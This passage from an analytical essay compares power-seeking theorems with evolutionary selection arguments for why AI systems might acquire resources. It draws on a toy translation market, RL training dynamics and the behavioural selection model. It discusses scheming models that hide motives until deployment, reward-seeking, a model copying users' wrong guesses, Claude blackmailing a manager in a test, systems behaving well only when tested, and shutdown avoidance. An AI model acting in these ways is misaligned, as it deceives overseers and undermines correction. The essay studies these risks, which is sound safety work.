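ΔT = E(ωs) − E(s) + E(ωΔs)

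Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so the average of ω is 1. The first two terms are therefore the covariance of ω and s:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

This is the equation from the translation market with average fitness set to 1. It assumes the model could already produce, however rarely, anything it can produce after the update.

Suppose a developer rewards a translation agent only for accuracy, and the agent sometimes asks for extra computing power before it starts. One update multiplies the probability of every accurate response by 1.2 and that of every inaccurate one by 0.8.

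| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for computing power, accurate | 30% | 36% |
| Asks for computing power, inaccurate | 10% | 8% |
| Doesn't ask, accurate | 20% | 24% |
| Doesn't ask, inaccurate | 40% | 32% |

Although the reward does not depend on requests, they rise from 40% to 44% of responses, and the covariance is 0.04. They rise because 75% of the responses with a request are accurate, compared with a third of those without one. If training continued in the same way until every translation was accurate, requests would level off at 60%.

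Soubki and colleagues call this kind of side effect "trait hitchhiking" and compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

The transmission term is zero in this example, because a response that asks for computing power does so whichever version of the model wrote it. All the change therefore counts as selection if the population consists of responses. If it consisted of models, it would have only one member in a training run, so the covariance would be zero and all the change would count as transmission. Whether training is selection depends partly on what we treat as the population, but the agent asks for computing power more often either way.

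### Hints, features and a hidden tug-of-war

The first of the three experiments uses a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each instead of a language model. The reward depends only on each action's hidden quality. Soubki and colleagues made a trait more common among good actions in some versions and among bad ones in others. Across 2,000 updates and five random seeds (repeat runs with different chance events), the trait rose in the first case and fell in the second, and the equation reproduced both curves. This match was guaranteed because every term can be calculated exactly in a finite table.

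In the second experiment, the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four options. In five versions, each prompt included a user's guess, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. A control version had no guesses. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, the researchers gave the model wrong guesses and measured how much changing the guess changed its answer, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model always copies the guess).

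The effect stayed near zero with no guesses, or with guesses that were right 10% or 25% of the time. When guesses were right at least half the time, some runs ended with the model following almost every wrong guess. This happened in one of three seeds at 50%, and in two of three at both 75% and 90%. The final Price estimates, averaged over seeds, differed from the measured changes by less than 0.016.

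Copying the user differs somewhat from a fox's floppy ears because it can itself earn reward. With four options, copying a guess that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, but a model that can't do arithmetic can do well by copying one that is right 75% of the time. The covariance doesn't distinguish a trait that earns reward from one that merely accompanies a trait that does. The same ambiguity applies to the translation agent's requests for computing power. Training it to stop asking would reduce its accuracy somewhat if the extra power improves its translations, but wouldn't if the requests just happen to accompany careful work.

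In the third experiment, the researchers tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with two billion parameters, while it trained on school mathematics problems. These features are patterns of activity that a separate program extracts from the network. At the start, five were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers, and five with neither. Over 20 updates and three runs, the features associated with correct answers generally grew stronger and those associated with wrong answers grew weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, though the model's accuracy kept improving afterwards. For the ten features linked to reward, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

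In those runs, the researchers froze the part of the network they were measuring, so transmission was zero. When they let the whole network change, transmission had a large effect on some features. During the first three updates, selection raised one feature by about 0.10, because the model wrote more responses that activated it. But the same responses came to activate it less, which lowered it by about 0.15. The feature therefore declined overall, and that total alone would not show that training was favouring the responses that activated it.

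None of this forecasts a training run, because calculating ω requires the updated model. The paper calls the equation an accounting mechanism and recommends tracking unwanted traits throughout training. It also suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward when such a trait appears. That could work for the translation agent's requests, but a penalty also favours any version of the trait that the scoring program fails to recognise. Christiano raised the same problem about selecting for systems that seem harmless.

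### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A response can also become more likely because training rewarded a different one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for reinforcement learning that resembles the replicator equation. The change in a response's probability is proportional to its current probability times an advantage. In the ordinary replicator equation, this advantage is a type's own fitness minus the average fitness. In the paper's equation, it is the sum of the rewards of all the responses the model might sample, each weighted by how strongly an update on that response carries over to the response in question. For example, a model that learns to check its work in algebra may start checking its work in chemistry.

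This kind of carry-over could favour motives that are useful in more situations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which training pressures make a trait more common, and aims to quantify arguments that researchers have mostly made in words. The paper reports that tests across different training pipelines support the framework. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

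Suppose a developer has enough compute for 1,000 updates and divides them evenly among the training environments. A habit that works in only one environment gets 100 updates' worth of reinforcement if there are 10 environments, but only two if there are 500. A strategy that works in every environment can gain from all 1,000 updates in both cases, as long as what it gains in one environment carries over to the rest.

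An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion about reasoning that aims explicitly at reward. Even if such reasoning is very rare at the start, it can dominate by the end if training is varied enough. For each tenfold drop in its starting probability, the variety must increase by roughly the same factor for it to still dominate. *Physics of RL* also allows for some motives being easier to improve than others. An AI that thinks about how its answers will be scored might find good strategies sooner, even if it does badly at first.

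Variety doesn't always have this effect. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers training that alternates between objectives, and describes three possible results: a generalist, a model that behaves differently in each environment, and a model that keeps switching strategies. The result depends partly on whether the model can tell the environments apart. The model's starting point also matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which an early lead compounds. A motive that already drives most of a model's behaviour has more chances to be reinforced than a rare one.

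### Three motives that earn the same reward

The toy models formalise an idea from Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). In their account, selection acts on "cognitive patterns", meaning any computations inside an AI that influence what it does. Training strengthens patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour, so we should expect a finished model to contain patterns whose effects on behaviour caused training to keep them.

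Some patterns are motivations, which favour actions that the AI expects to lead to a certain result, even one as small as closing a bracket in a line of code. Mallen and Shlegeris don't assume that an AI has one coherent goal, or anything inside it that looks like a desire.

In one application of the model, a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for getting good grades from a second AI system that reviews its work. Some of the tests contain mistakes. An agent that only wanted to write correct code would fail those tests and lose reward, so the motivation its developers intended isn't the fittest one. In the simplest version of the model, three other kinds of motivation are as fit as each other.

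| Motivation | Why it does well in training | What to expect after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking: the AI wants reward, or influence over its later behaviour, for its own sake | Training selects for the thing it wants, or something close to it | It probably goes on following whatever selection pressures it meets |
| Scheming: the AI wants something else in the long run and needs to reach deployment to get it | Earning reward is a means of being deployed | It tries to gain long-term power |
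| A kludge of narrower drives | Between them, the drives cover the tasks in training | It depends on the drives, and may look much like training |

Instrumental convergence matters again in the scheming row. Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers to pursue power because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. The same reasoning explains why so many long-term goals survive training, since an AI with almost any of them has a reason to score well. The optimality argument therefore identifies which goals lead to the selected behaviour, and selection explains why an AI might still have one of those goals after training.

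We can't tell which of the three motivations a model has by watching it in training, because all three produce the same behaviour there. OpenAI mentions a more ordinary case of this problem, in which a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. For resource acquisition, the difference could be large. All three motivations might lead the translation agent to ask for computing power whenever that improved its score, but only a scheming agent would have a general reason to hoard it for later.

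Mallen and Shlegeris use what they call implicit priors to judge which motivation is more likely, and the priors conflict. Simple goals that work everywhere may need fewer parameters, which favours fitness-seeking and scheming. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that an AI that wants reward needs no extra reasoning to connect a distant goal with its current task. A prior that favours less reasoning therefore counts against scheming, and it may favour narrow drives over both scheming and fitness-seeking. But far more possible goals lead to scheming than to fitness-seeking, which favours scheming.

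That last consideration is the count of goals again, and it needs the assumption Krakovna and Kramar needed, that training is about equally likely to produce any goal that fits. Turner's objections to that assumption apply here too. The behavioural selection model still uses the weakest step in the optimality argument, but relies on it less, because the count is only one of several considerations behind the prediction.

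Training also doesn't always find the fittest motivation. Current models probably fail to learn some ways of cheating that would earn more reward only because they never try them during training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that the same is true of motives, because reward can strengthen or weaken only those that influence the model's behaviour during training. Developers also test models and retrain the ones they dislike. An AI that shows in those tests that it is motivated by reward may lose out to one that hides this, or to one with better motives.

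Mallen has since said that the original post should have made clearer that it leaves out what an AI might come to want by reflecting on its own motives. Mallen thinks such reflection could be the main cause of AI motivations. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than from what helped their distant ancestors reproduce, and Mallen expects something similar in AI systems once they have better memories and can communicate more with one another. Their motivations may then keep changing after release.

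### From selection pressure to kind of agent

In 2021, the researcher John Wentworth proposed a more ambitious version of this project, which he called "selection theorems". Such a theorem would prove what kind of agent a selection process, such as evolution, machine learning or a market, favours across a broad class of environments. Wentworth was especially interested in an agent's structure, such as whether it has anything like a goal or a model of the world, and how it represents them. Blume and Easley's result about investors has roughly this form, because it shows that competition for wealth favours agents that act as if they were maximising the logarithm of wealth.

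The power-seeking theorems instead assume an agent that already chooses well, or one whose choices change with its goal, and derive results about its choices. A selection theorem could support that assumption by showing that a certain kind of training produces such agents. For resource acquisition, the most useful version would identify which training environments produce a habit of gathering resources that persists when the task no longer calls for it. Mallen and Shlegeris ask the same question, but they offer a causal diagram and informal priors rather than a theorem.

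It is also unclear what the theorem should be about. In evolution, individual organisms live or die, but many computations inside a neural network share the same parameters, and it can be hard to say where one ends and another begins. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) describes giving up the idea that circuits (small working parts of a network) are units of selection, after coming to think that the real difficulty is defining a circuit. Predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment.

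The unit of selection also affects behaviour. If selection acts on whole policies, a policy does best by earning as much reward as it can in every episode. If it acts on separate tendencies within a policy, each tendency is reinforced only by rewards for behaviour it helped produce. An AI that understood this and wanted to keep a particular value might pass up rewards for acting against that value, to avoid reinforcing the opposite tendency.

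### What changes after release

In training, developers choose what counts as fitness, so a response that obtains more computing power becomes more common only if it scores better or resembles responses that do. In the translation market, extra computing power is an advantage in itself. A developer could therefore train an agent to ask for as little computing power as possible, and versions that ask for more could still gain market share after deployment.

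Variation also has different sources in training and deployment. During training, one model generates all the responses, and an update to any of them can alter the rest. *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, uses this by splitting each update into a selection part, which favours sequences the model already tends to produce, and a transmission part, which moves it towards new ones. Deployed agents can diverge in ways that no single update controls, because different owners give them different prompts, memories and tools.

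Deployed copies may also all do badly at the same time. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a lineage of copies that inherit a rule for choosing between two objectives. In each generation, all the copies face the same situation, and nobody knows in advance which objective will be rewarded. Selection then favours the rule that makes the lineage grow fastest in the long run, which can differ from the rule that gets the most reward on average.

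Lo and Zhao's lineage, which grows fastest by splitting its choices 70 to 30, shows the difference. Training on average reward would teach a model to make the likelier choice every time, because that succeeds 70% of the time, while splitting succeeds only 58% of the time. But a lineage that always made the same choice would die out the first time that choice was wrong. For the same reason, selection could favour deployed agents that hold more in reserve than their training would suggest, since copies that all put everything into growth could go bankrupt in the same bad month.

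## Does each argument predict what one AI will do, or how common a behaviour becomes?

The prediction that AI will mostly acquire resources could mean that acquiring resources is the best course under most of the goals an AI could have, that most AI systems acquire resources, or that the systems that acquire resources hold most of the total, even if those systems are few. The power-seeking theorems are about goals, whereas selection arguments are about systems or resources. Inferring one of these claims from another requires an extra premise.

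### From most goals to most systems

Turner and colleagues point out that their main results apply to individual reward functions as well as to distributions over them. The results still don't establish what a particular agent will do, because they count reward functions and the agent's own may be an exception. To turn the count into an expectation, the paper adds the assumption that the observer has no prior information about the agent's goal.

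In Tarsney's account of such ignorance, the observer treats the goal as randomly generated, so swapping the values of two outcomes never makes a goal more or less likely, and rules out no goal in advance. This gives a probability about one unknown agent. It would be the same if people only ever built one AI, so it isn't yet a claim about how common a behaviour is.

Thorstad considers how someone might extend the argument from one agent to many. If a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given the agent a permuted goal, then developers who train many such agents are in effect drawing goals at random, and should expect many of the agents to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that the model doesn't include training or the learning of values, so it can't support the premise that the agent could easily have had a permuted goal.

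Even random draws wouldn't be enough to predict how common a behaviour becomes unless there were many of them. Suppose each draw has a 75% chance of producing a goal that favours avoiding shutdown. If 1,000 developers each train their own translation agent and the draws are independent, about 750 agents will avoid shutdown. If one developer trains a single model and sells 1,000 copies, one draw sets the goal for all of them. The expected number is still 750, but there is a 75% chance that all the copies will avoid shutdown and a 25% chance that none will.

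### From most resources to most systems

In the translation market, the ten agents that reinvest more hold half the computing power after 99 months. That calculation did not specify whether agents get bigger or make copies of themselves, each the size of an original agent.

| At month 99 | Agents get bigger | Agents copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fast agents | 10 | About 125,000 |
| Number of slow agents | 990 | About 124,000 |
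| Fast type's share of agents | 1% | 50% |
| Fast type's share of computing power | 50% | 50% |

If all agents get bigger instead of copying themselves, the fast type stays at 1% of agents, but it holds 92% of the computing power by month 150. The two shares can also move in opposite directions. If the fast agents get bigger while the slow ones copy themselves, the fast type falls from 1% of agents to less than 0.01% by month 99, while its share of the computing power rises to half.

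Hendrycks's conclusion is about "the most influential AI agents", which makes it closer to a claim about resources than to one about how many agents behave a certain way. He also notes that retention doesn't require reproduction. His argument could therefore succeed even if nearly every AI system stayed harmless, as long as the few exceptions held most of the power.

The table lists the premises that would connect the three claims. "Acquisitive" systems are those that acquire resources.

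| From | To | Premise to add |
|---|---|---|
| Most goals favour acquiring resources | Most systems are acquisitive | Developers in effect draw goals at random, many times over, and the systems pursue those goals competently |
| Most systems are acquisitive | Most goals favour acquiring resources | Existing systems have a fair sample of the possible goals, and acquire resources because their goals favour it |
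| Acquisitive systems hold most resources | Most systems are acquisitive | Growth comes from copying rather than accumulation, and all systems are about the same size |
| Most systems are acquisitive | Acquisitive systems hold most resources | Acquisitive systems aren't much smaller than the others |

### From a trend to a motive

The fast type's share would rise from 1% to 50% in the same way even if the fast agents wanted nothing, so the rise doesn't show that they want computing power. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that needs to get inside a grazing animal. It makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant, but the fluke doesn't plan this.

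In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober made the stronger claim that natural selection can't explain why a particular individual has the traits it has. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, defends this view with an example. Rose prefers blue-eyed partners, which explains why all her partners have blue eyes. But her current partner, Thom, had blue eyes before they met, so her preference doesn't explain why he has them. Similarly, selection explains why half of the computing power runs under the fast setting. But each of the original ten agents has that setting because a developer shipped it that way, and would have had it even if the market had favoured slow agents.

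Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, disagrees with Sober's argument, which treats selection as relevant only if different selection would have given the same individual a different trait. Birch imagines a dark moth that inherited its colour, in a place where pale moths never survive long enough to breed. If its parents had carried the gene for pale colouring, the moth would not have existed, so it would not have been pale. By Sober's standard, its parents' genes would be irrelevant to its colour, which is absurd. Witteveen replies that such objections misunderstand what it takes to explain why something is one way rather than another.

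This dispute matters less for AI than it might seem. If Birch is right, past selection helps explain why a later copy of a fast agent reinvests, but that doesn't show that the copy wants to be rich.

The population can sometimes change an individual, for example when a slow agent imitates its successful neighbours. Witteveen discusses a similar case in biology, in which an organism develops a trait only if enough of its neighbours have a certain trait, and selection maintains the number of such neighbours. He classifies this as a developmental explanation that includes some selection. Reinforcement learning fits the same description, because selection among a model's responses is part of how that model develops. An agent's training, its instructions and what it has copied from others are therefore better evidence of whether it has a motive to acquire resources than the market share of its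 type.

### Firms that grow because of their agents

A similar mistake can occur with agents and firms. Suppose one firm has only fast agents and grows by 10% a month, while another has only slow ones and grows by 5%. Each agent would grow at the same rate in either firm, so the firms' growth differs only because their agents differ. In a 2010 lecture at LSE, the philosopher Samir Okasha called this kind of side effect a "cross-level byproduct". Someone who looked only at the firms' growth could wrongly conclude that competition between firms favours those that reinvest.

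The Price equation alone doesn't show whether selection acts on groups. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Okasha's *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, a natural reading of the equation implies that it does whenever a group's average trait varies with its fitness. Okasha rejects that conclusion.

One way to check whether the firm makes a difference is to ask what would happen if an agent moved to the other one. In the earlier example of Strict and Lax, a keeper's holdings grow by 11% a month at Strict but would grow by only 3% at Lax, because so many other keepers there have drained the shared pool. In the example with only fast or only slow agents, the firm makes no difference, so the fast agents would grow just as quickly if a regulator ended competition between the two firms.

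### From harmless agents to a harmless market

Suppose an auditor examines all 1,000 translation agents and finds that each one obeys the law, follows its owner's instructions and shuts down when told to. Ten of them could still end up with half of the computing power without trying to harm anyone, and other firms might then have to pay more for what is left. The auditor could miss this by studying the agents one at a time, because the outcome depends on how fast they grow relative to one another.

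An auditor who examines only a sample of agents could miss the fast ones. If the fast agents grow without making copies, a random sample of 50 agents has about a 60% chance of including none of them, even at month 99. The auditor would do much better to pick random units of computing power and examine the agents that control them. With five such picks, the chance of missing the fast agents would be about 3%.

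Someone could make the same mistake by generalising from one well-behaved model to the whole market. Thorstad's example of GPT-4o refusing to give people tumours is some evidence about that model, but not about which models will spread. Hendrycks argues that altruistic AI systems will be outcompeted by less altruistic ones, even if some developers succeed in building them.

### How soon, and what an exception shows

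According to the optimality argument, an agent may start acquiring resources the first time it recognises that doing so would serve its goal. Krakovna and Kramar's result, for example, is about a single choice in a new situation. If all 1,000 agents ran on the same model, an update that improved its planning could suddenly change their behaviour.

Selection takes repeated rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes how a trait that begins in one or a few members of a population can spread over many rounds, and how repeated selection could turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye. The rounds could be short for AI systems, which Hendrycks thinks might eventually modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. But selection can't favour a modification until that modification affects growth. If reinvesting takes a month to increase growth, producing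 a thousand versions an hour won't let selection favour the best rate of reinvestment any sooner.

A competent agent that ignores an opportunity to gain resources doesn't contradict a theorem about most goals, but it could count against the premise that training draws goals at random. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, if three states qualify for the reward swap, up to a quarter of the compatible goals favour shutdown, so an agent that prefers shutdown wouldn't be very surprising. If 99 states qualify, at most 1% of the goals favour shutdown, and even one such agent would be good evidence against a random draw.

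Restrained agents are consistent with the selection argument, since the translation market starts with 990 of them. It would count against the argument if agents that reinvest more failed to gain market share over many months. That would suggest that reinvesting doesn't make them grow faster, or that they don't keep their reinvestment setting.

Even if only one of the 1,000 agents had the fast setting, instead of ten, it would hold half of the computing power after about 148 months. That is only about four years later than the ten fast agents would together.

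### When reasoning starts the change and growth spreads it

Selection can only spread a trait that some agent already has, and an agent's reasoning can introduce that trait. Hendrycks combines the two in a fictional story about the future. Some AI agents seek power and protect themselves because this helps them achieve their goals. Companies and governments then adopt the most effective agents to keep up with their rivals, so these behaviours spread.

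Combining them can have a large effect. Suppose all 1,000 translation agents start with the slow setting. Each month, a slow agent has a one in 1,000 chance of working out that reinvesting more would serve its goal and then switching permanently. As before, agents grow by getting bigger.

| What is at work | When fast agents hold half of the computing power |
|---|---|
| Faster growth, but no agent ever switches | Never |
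| Switching, but no faster growth | After about 693 months (58 years) |
| Both | After about 82 months (7 years) |

When both operate, only about 79 of the 1,000 agents have switched by the time those 79 hold half of the computing power. The combined argument therefore requires only a few agents that act on goals favouring resource acquisition, provided the market lets them grow faster than the rest and they don't switch back.

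Reasoning can also limit the effect of selection. If each fast agent has a 5% chance every month of deciding that it has enough and returning to the slow setting, the fast agents' share of the computing power levels off at about 10%.

Selection may in turn make the optimality argument more informative, because Tarsney's result predicts more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. If the original ten fast agents grow by getting bigger, each holds about 5% of all computing power at month 99, up from 0.1% at the start, which is much closer to absolute power but still far from it. If they grow by copying, no single agent gets any closer, and the 125,000 fast agents would have to act together to use their combined computing power. Hendrycks's argument about kin selection gives some reason to think that identical copies might do so.

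## Do selection arguments escape the objections to the theorems?

If selection can spread a habit that only a few agents start with, a defender might use a selection argument instead of the theorems to avoid the objections to them. This works fairly well for the objections about goals, because a selection argument doesn't involve goals, but less well for the objections about resources and danger.

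| Objection to the theorems | Verdict for selection arguments | What a defender of selection has to show instead |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution over goals is arbitrary | Escaped | Some acquisitive variants arise |
| Real agents aren't optimal or coherent | Escaped | One acquisitive habit lasts |
| Permuted values don't affect what an agent does | Escaped | The variants exist, or soon will |
| Keeping options open isn't taking resources | Weakened | Taking resources makes a type grow faster |
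| Wanting some power isn't wanting a catastrophic amount | Still standing | Growth continues until people lose control |
| Developers could easily fix the problem | Weakened | Nobody controls what spreads |

### The objections about goals

The theorems depend on how goals are counted, and a different count can change their result. A selection argument needs some acquisitive variants to start with, but how many there are matters much less. In the translation market, a fast type that starts with a millionth of the computing power reaches half of it in about 25 years, unless bad luck wipes it out first.

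Relabelling doesn't change the result either. In the Dreamland example, splitting one harmless state into ten reversed the count of goals. But if an economist splits the slow setting into ten with different names, the fast type's share stays the same, because the growth rates haven't changed.

Selection can favour acquisitive agents only if some already exist. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected the keys and ignored the chests. Training produced this hoarder, whatever share of possible goals favours hoarding. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become less likely as systems become more capable, but one such agent in a thousand may be enough for selection to act on. A better objection is that an agent that neglected its task would soon lose its customers, so selection would favour only hoarders that still did their jobs.

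Selection arguments don't require agents to be rational. Hendrycks expects selfish behaviour from AI systems "with or without intent". The optimality argument doesn't require much rationality either. Tarsney describes it as requiring only that agents be minimally good at choosing means to their ends. But in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* (2026), an essay published by Human Progress, Boudry doubts that AI systems have ends of the right kind, observing that no chess program resists being switched off when it is about to deliver mate.

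Boudry similarly thinks that when Claude blackmailed a manager in a test, it was continuing a story in which every detail pointed towards blackmail. This makes no difference to selection. If blackmail won a system more computing power and the habit persisted, the system would gain just as much whether it was role-playing or really wanted to survive.

Selection arguments still require agents to have consistent habits, even if their goals are inconsistent. Boudry calls current agents a "hot mess", meaning that they are unpredictable and often incoherent. An agent that reinvests one month and forgets to the next has no lasting trait for selection to spread.

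Thorstad's objection about permuted values also loses its force when the variants already exist. Thorstad allows that some people may have had a robber's values, and a few robbers are enough for selection. If robbery made their wealth grow faster than other people's and nobody stopped them, their share of all wealth would grow, however decent everyone else was. The objection still has some force when a forecast depends on a variant nobody has built yet, such as an agent that hides its selfishness for years. The forecaster then has to explain why such an agent could easily arise.

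### When taking resources helps a type grow

Turner and colleagues could only conjecture that agents which keep their options open will also take resources. In the translation market, agents grow by buying computing power, so no such conjecture is needed. Growth rates can also rank types of agent that trade one kind of power for another, which no general measure of power can do, but the ranking holds only for that market.

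In other settings, taking resources may not help. Hendrycks replaces instrumental convergence with "fitness convergence", in which AI systems come to share whatever traits help them spread. He points out that an agent which hoards power may not survive among rivals. It might do better to use its resources to produce offspring, and to make them slightly different from itself so that a rival can't defeat them all by finding one weakness. Selection can also favour less power, as it did when elephants in places without predators evolved to be smaller and weaker. Hendrycks also thinks that an AI obsessed with making paperclips would be unfit if it had to compete with AI systems without that obsession.

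People's reactions affect fitness too. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a human population and an AI population, in which AI behaviour affects human growth and people's responses affect AI reproduction. An acquisitive type could therefore grow more slowly than a modest one if people refused to run it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people will, at least at first, decide which systems receive computing power and so which lineages expand. While that lasts, an AI system gains resources by having the traits those people want, which may or may not include acquisitiveness.

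### From a market to humanity

In the optimality argument, an agent that seeks catastrophic power must have unusual priorities, and Thorstad describes two kinds. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent cares much less about disempowering people than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that a feasible amount of it outweighs the harm. Selection requires neither, because the resources held by a type of agent can grow for years without any agent considering the harm. Hendrycks compares this to what is happening to gorillas, which are at risk of extinction because their needs conflict with human goals, though most people don't want to hurt them.

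But dominating one market is very different from disempowering humanity. If translation uses a thousandth of the world's computing power, a type with 99% of the translation market holds less than a thousandth of the total. To gain a much larger share, it would need a growth advantage in other markets too. People would also have to lose control of what it earned, because otherwise its growth would only make its owners rich.

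Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. This is more reassuring about AI systems that depend on people than about systems that don't. Boudry acknowledges that our ancestors are an important exception, since they wiped out several species of large animals, but replies that those animals were no match for them, whereas escaped AI systems would have to compete with well-behaved ones. The selection argument doesn't require any agent to be willing to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't follow that growth would continue until a catastrophe occurred.

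### Who has to apply the fix?

Like Thorstad's Dreamland, Boudry's more practical proposal is a fix for individual agents. It would give AI systems goals that apply only while they are running, and reduce their reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown. If this worked, an agent fixed this way would no longer pose the threat the theorems describe. But in the translation market, developers would have to fix nearly every fast agent, because correcting nine of the ten would only delay the fast type's rise.

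Developers could instead change what spreads, for example by copying the settings of the most accurate agents. Hendrycks sees other obstacles to such artificial selection besides competition from less careful developers. Society might come to depend on some agents so heavily that replacing them would be like shutting down the internet to design a more secure one. Systems might also behave well only during tests, much as Volkswagen's cars emitted less when regulators tested them. Müller and colleagues add that there is a trade-off between a system's usefulness and how easy it is to control.

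Unlike evolution, developers can try to prevent power-seeking. Carlsmith (2022) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that training AI systems not to seek power might not be very hard if developers actively try. Whether that would be enough depends on how many developers there are. One company that supplied every agent could fix them all, but in an open market some people would profit from not applying the fix.

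### Four extra burdens

Thorstad, drawing on Gallow's work, suggests that the case for dangerous power-seeking needs more substantive assumptions about what AI systems are like and what motivates them. Selection arguments replace some of these with assumptions about the environment, including four that the theorems don't need:

1. Heredity: an acquisitive trait has to last or pass to later versions. An agent that reasons its way to avoiding the off switch needs to do so only once.
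2. Enough generations: selection has to run for long enough between interruptions. Suppose a new model replaces every translation agent once a year, and 1% of the computing power starts out with the fast setting each time. The fast type then never gets beyond 1.7%.
3. Sustained competition: the acquisitive type has to keep its growth advantage. A single AI with no rivals could still have a reason to acquire resources, but there would be nothing to select.
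4. No coordinating authority: nobody can be both able and willing to stop the acquisitive type from spreading. A world government that controlled every copy of every AI system could do this, yet the theorem about avoiding shutdown would apply to its systems as much as to anyone else's.

The number of generations depends on what selection has to produce. Boudry thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to arise, unless somebody programmed it directly. Selection can be much quicker when it only has to spread something that some agents already have, such as a setting or a drive produced by training.

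Hendrycks argues that anyone who considers natural selection among AI systems negligible must show either that it won't happen or that it will be weak because the systems will adapt slowly, come in few kinds and hardly compete. This seems to ask too much, since very weak competition might be enough to keep selection weak even if there were many kinds of AI. The argument also concerns only whether selection happens, so someone who predicts that it will favour acquisitive AI still has to explain why acquiring resources would help a system spread.

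### How writers rank the two arguments

Boudry makes the most explicit comparison in "Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?", calling the argument from instrumental convergence "weak and speculative" beside Darwinian selection. A version published by Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), calls selection "a proven mechanism" for producing selfish and aggressive creatures and says instrumental convergence rests on "contested assumptions" about how thinking and motivation are connected.

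Hendrycks also prefers the evolutionary argument. He thinks earlier accounts relied on fragile mechanisms, such as a flaw in training that makes an AI value the means to its goal for their own sake. *There is only one goal or drive*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about instrumental convergence have the right conclusion but that "the working is backwards". The standard argument starts with a goal, such as managing someone's diary, and derives self-preservation from it, whereas the essay treats self-perpetuation as the basic drive.

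Boudry and Hendrycks therefore agree on the ranking but disagree about the danger, because Boudry doesn't think AI is yet under the kind of selection that produces selfishness. The ranking doesn't tell us which argument should worry us more, because a proven mechanism can contribute less to the overall risk than a doubtful one if it is less likely to operate. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that AI comes under open selection, and a 90% chance that this would make it dangerously acquisitive. The risk by that route is 9%. If there is a 60% chance that AI systems develop lasting goals, and a 20% chance that those goals would make them dangerously acquisitive, the risk by that route is 12%.

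Carlsmith's report comes closest to disputing the ranking, although it is four years older than Boudry's essays. It considers the objection that people seek power because of their evolutionary history, which AI systems won't share. Carlsmith replies that some versions of this objection ignore instrumental convergence. An AI might seek power because power is useful, even if it has no evolved desire for it. Like the objection, the 2026 paper *Instrumental succession* contrasts evolved humans with engineered AI.

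Boudry's low ranking of instrumental convergence depends on AI goals remaining narrow and temporary. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that describing AI systems as having motivations is useful and predictive. A reader of Boudry's later essay on what AI wants objected that agents already pursue goals over short periods, and that these periods are quickly getting longer. If that continues, Boudry's case against instrumental convergence will weaken, whether or not AI systems ever evolve.

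### Can one argument fill the other's gaps?

A defender of the claim that AI systems will acquire resources needs only one of the two arguments to be right. If each had a 10% chance of being right and they were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one was right. But they probably aren't independent, because a developer that trained acquisitive habits out of its models and controlled every copy would undermine both. The chance that at least one was right would then be between 10% and 19%.

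A defender can also combine the arguments by claiming that reasoning produces a few acquisitive agents and selection then spreads them. The combined argument doesn't need the premises about most goals and random draws. It also eases the burden of showing that there will be enough generations, because selection no longer has to create an acquisitive drive, but the other three burdens remain.

Defenders run into problems when they switch between the arguments to avoid objections. For example, a defender who says that selection will produce power-hungry agents can't also rely on those agents to deceive the developers who control selection. Boudry and Friederich point out this circularity in *The Selfish Machine*. The defender can avoid it by giving separate evidence that training sometimes produces such agents.

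The premises can also conflict. The optimality argument is most convincing for very capable planners, but such planners might direct their own evolution. A single planner in charge of everything could end selection. With several planners, each could design its successors carefully and still lose ground to a faster-growing rival. The joint argument is therefore strongest for AI systems that plan well individually but can't make binding agreements with one another.

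## What have experiments with populations of AI agents found?

Researchers can test parts of the selection argument by putting AI agents in a simulated market, setting a rule for which ones survive, and observing which behaviours spread. Such an experiment can show which traits the rule favours and whether anyone meant to reward them. It can't show that variation, heredity and differential fitness arise on their own if the experimenter built them in.

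### Silent calculators

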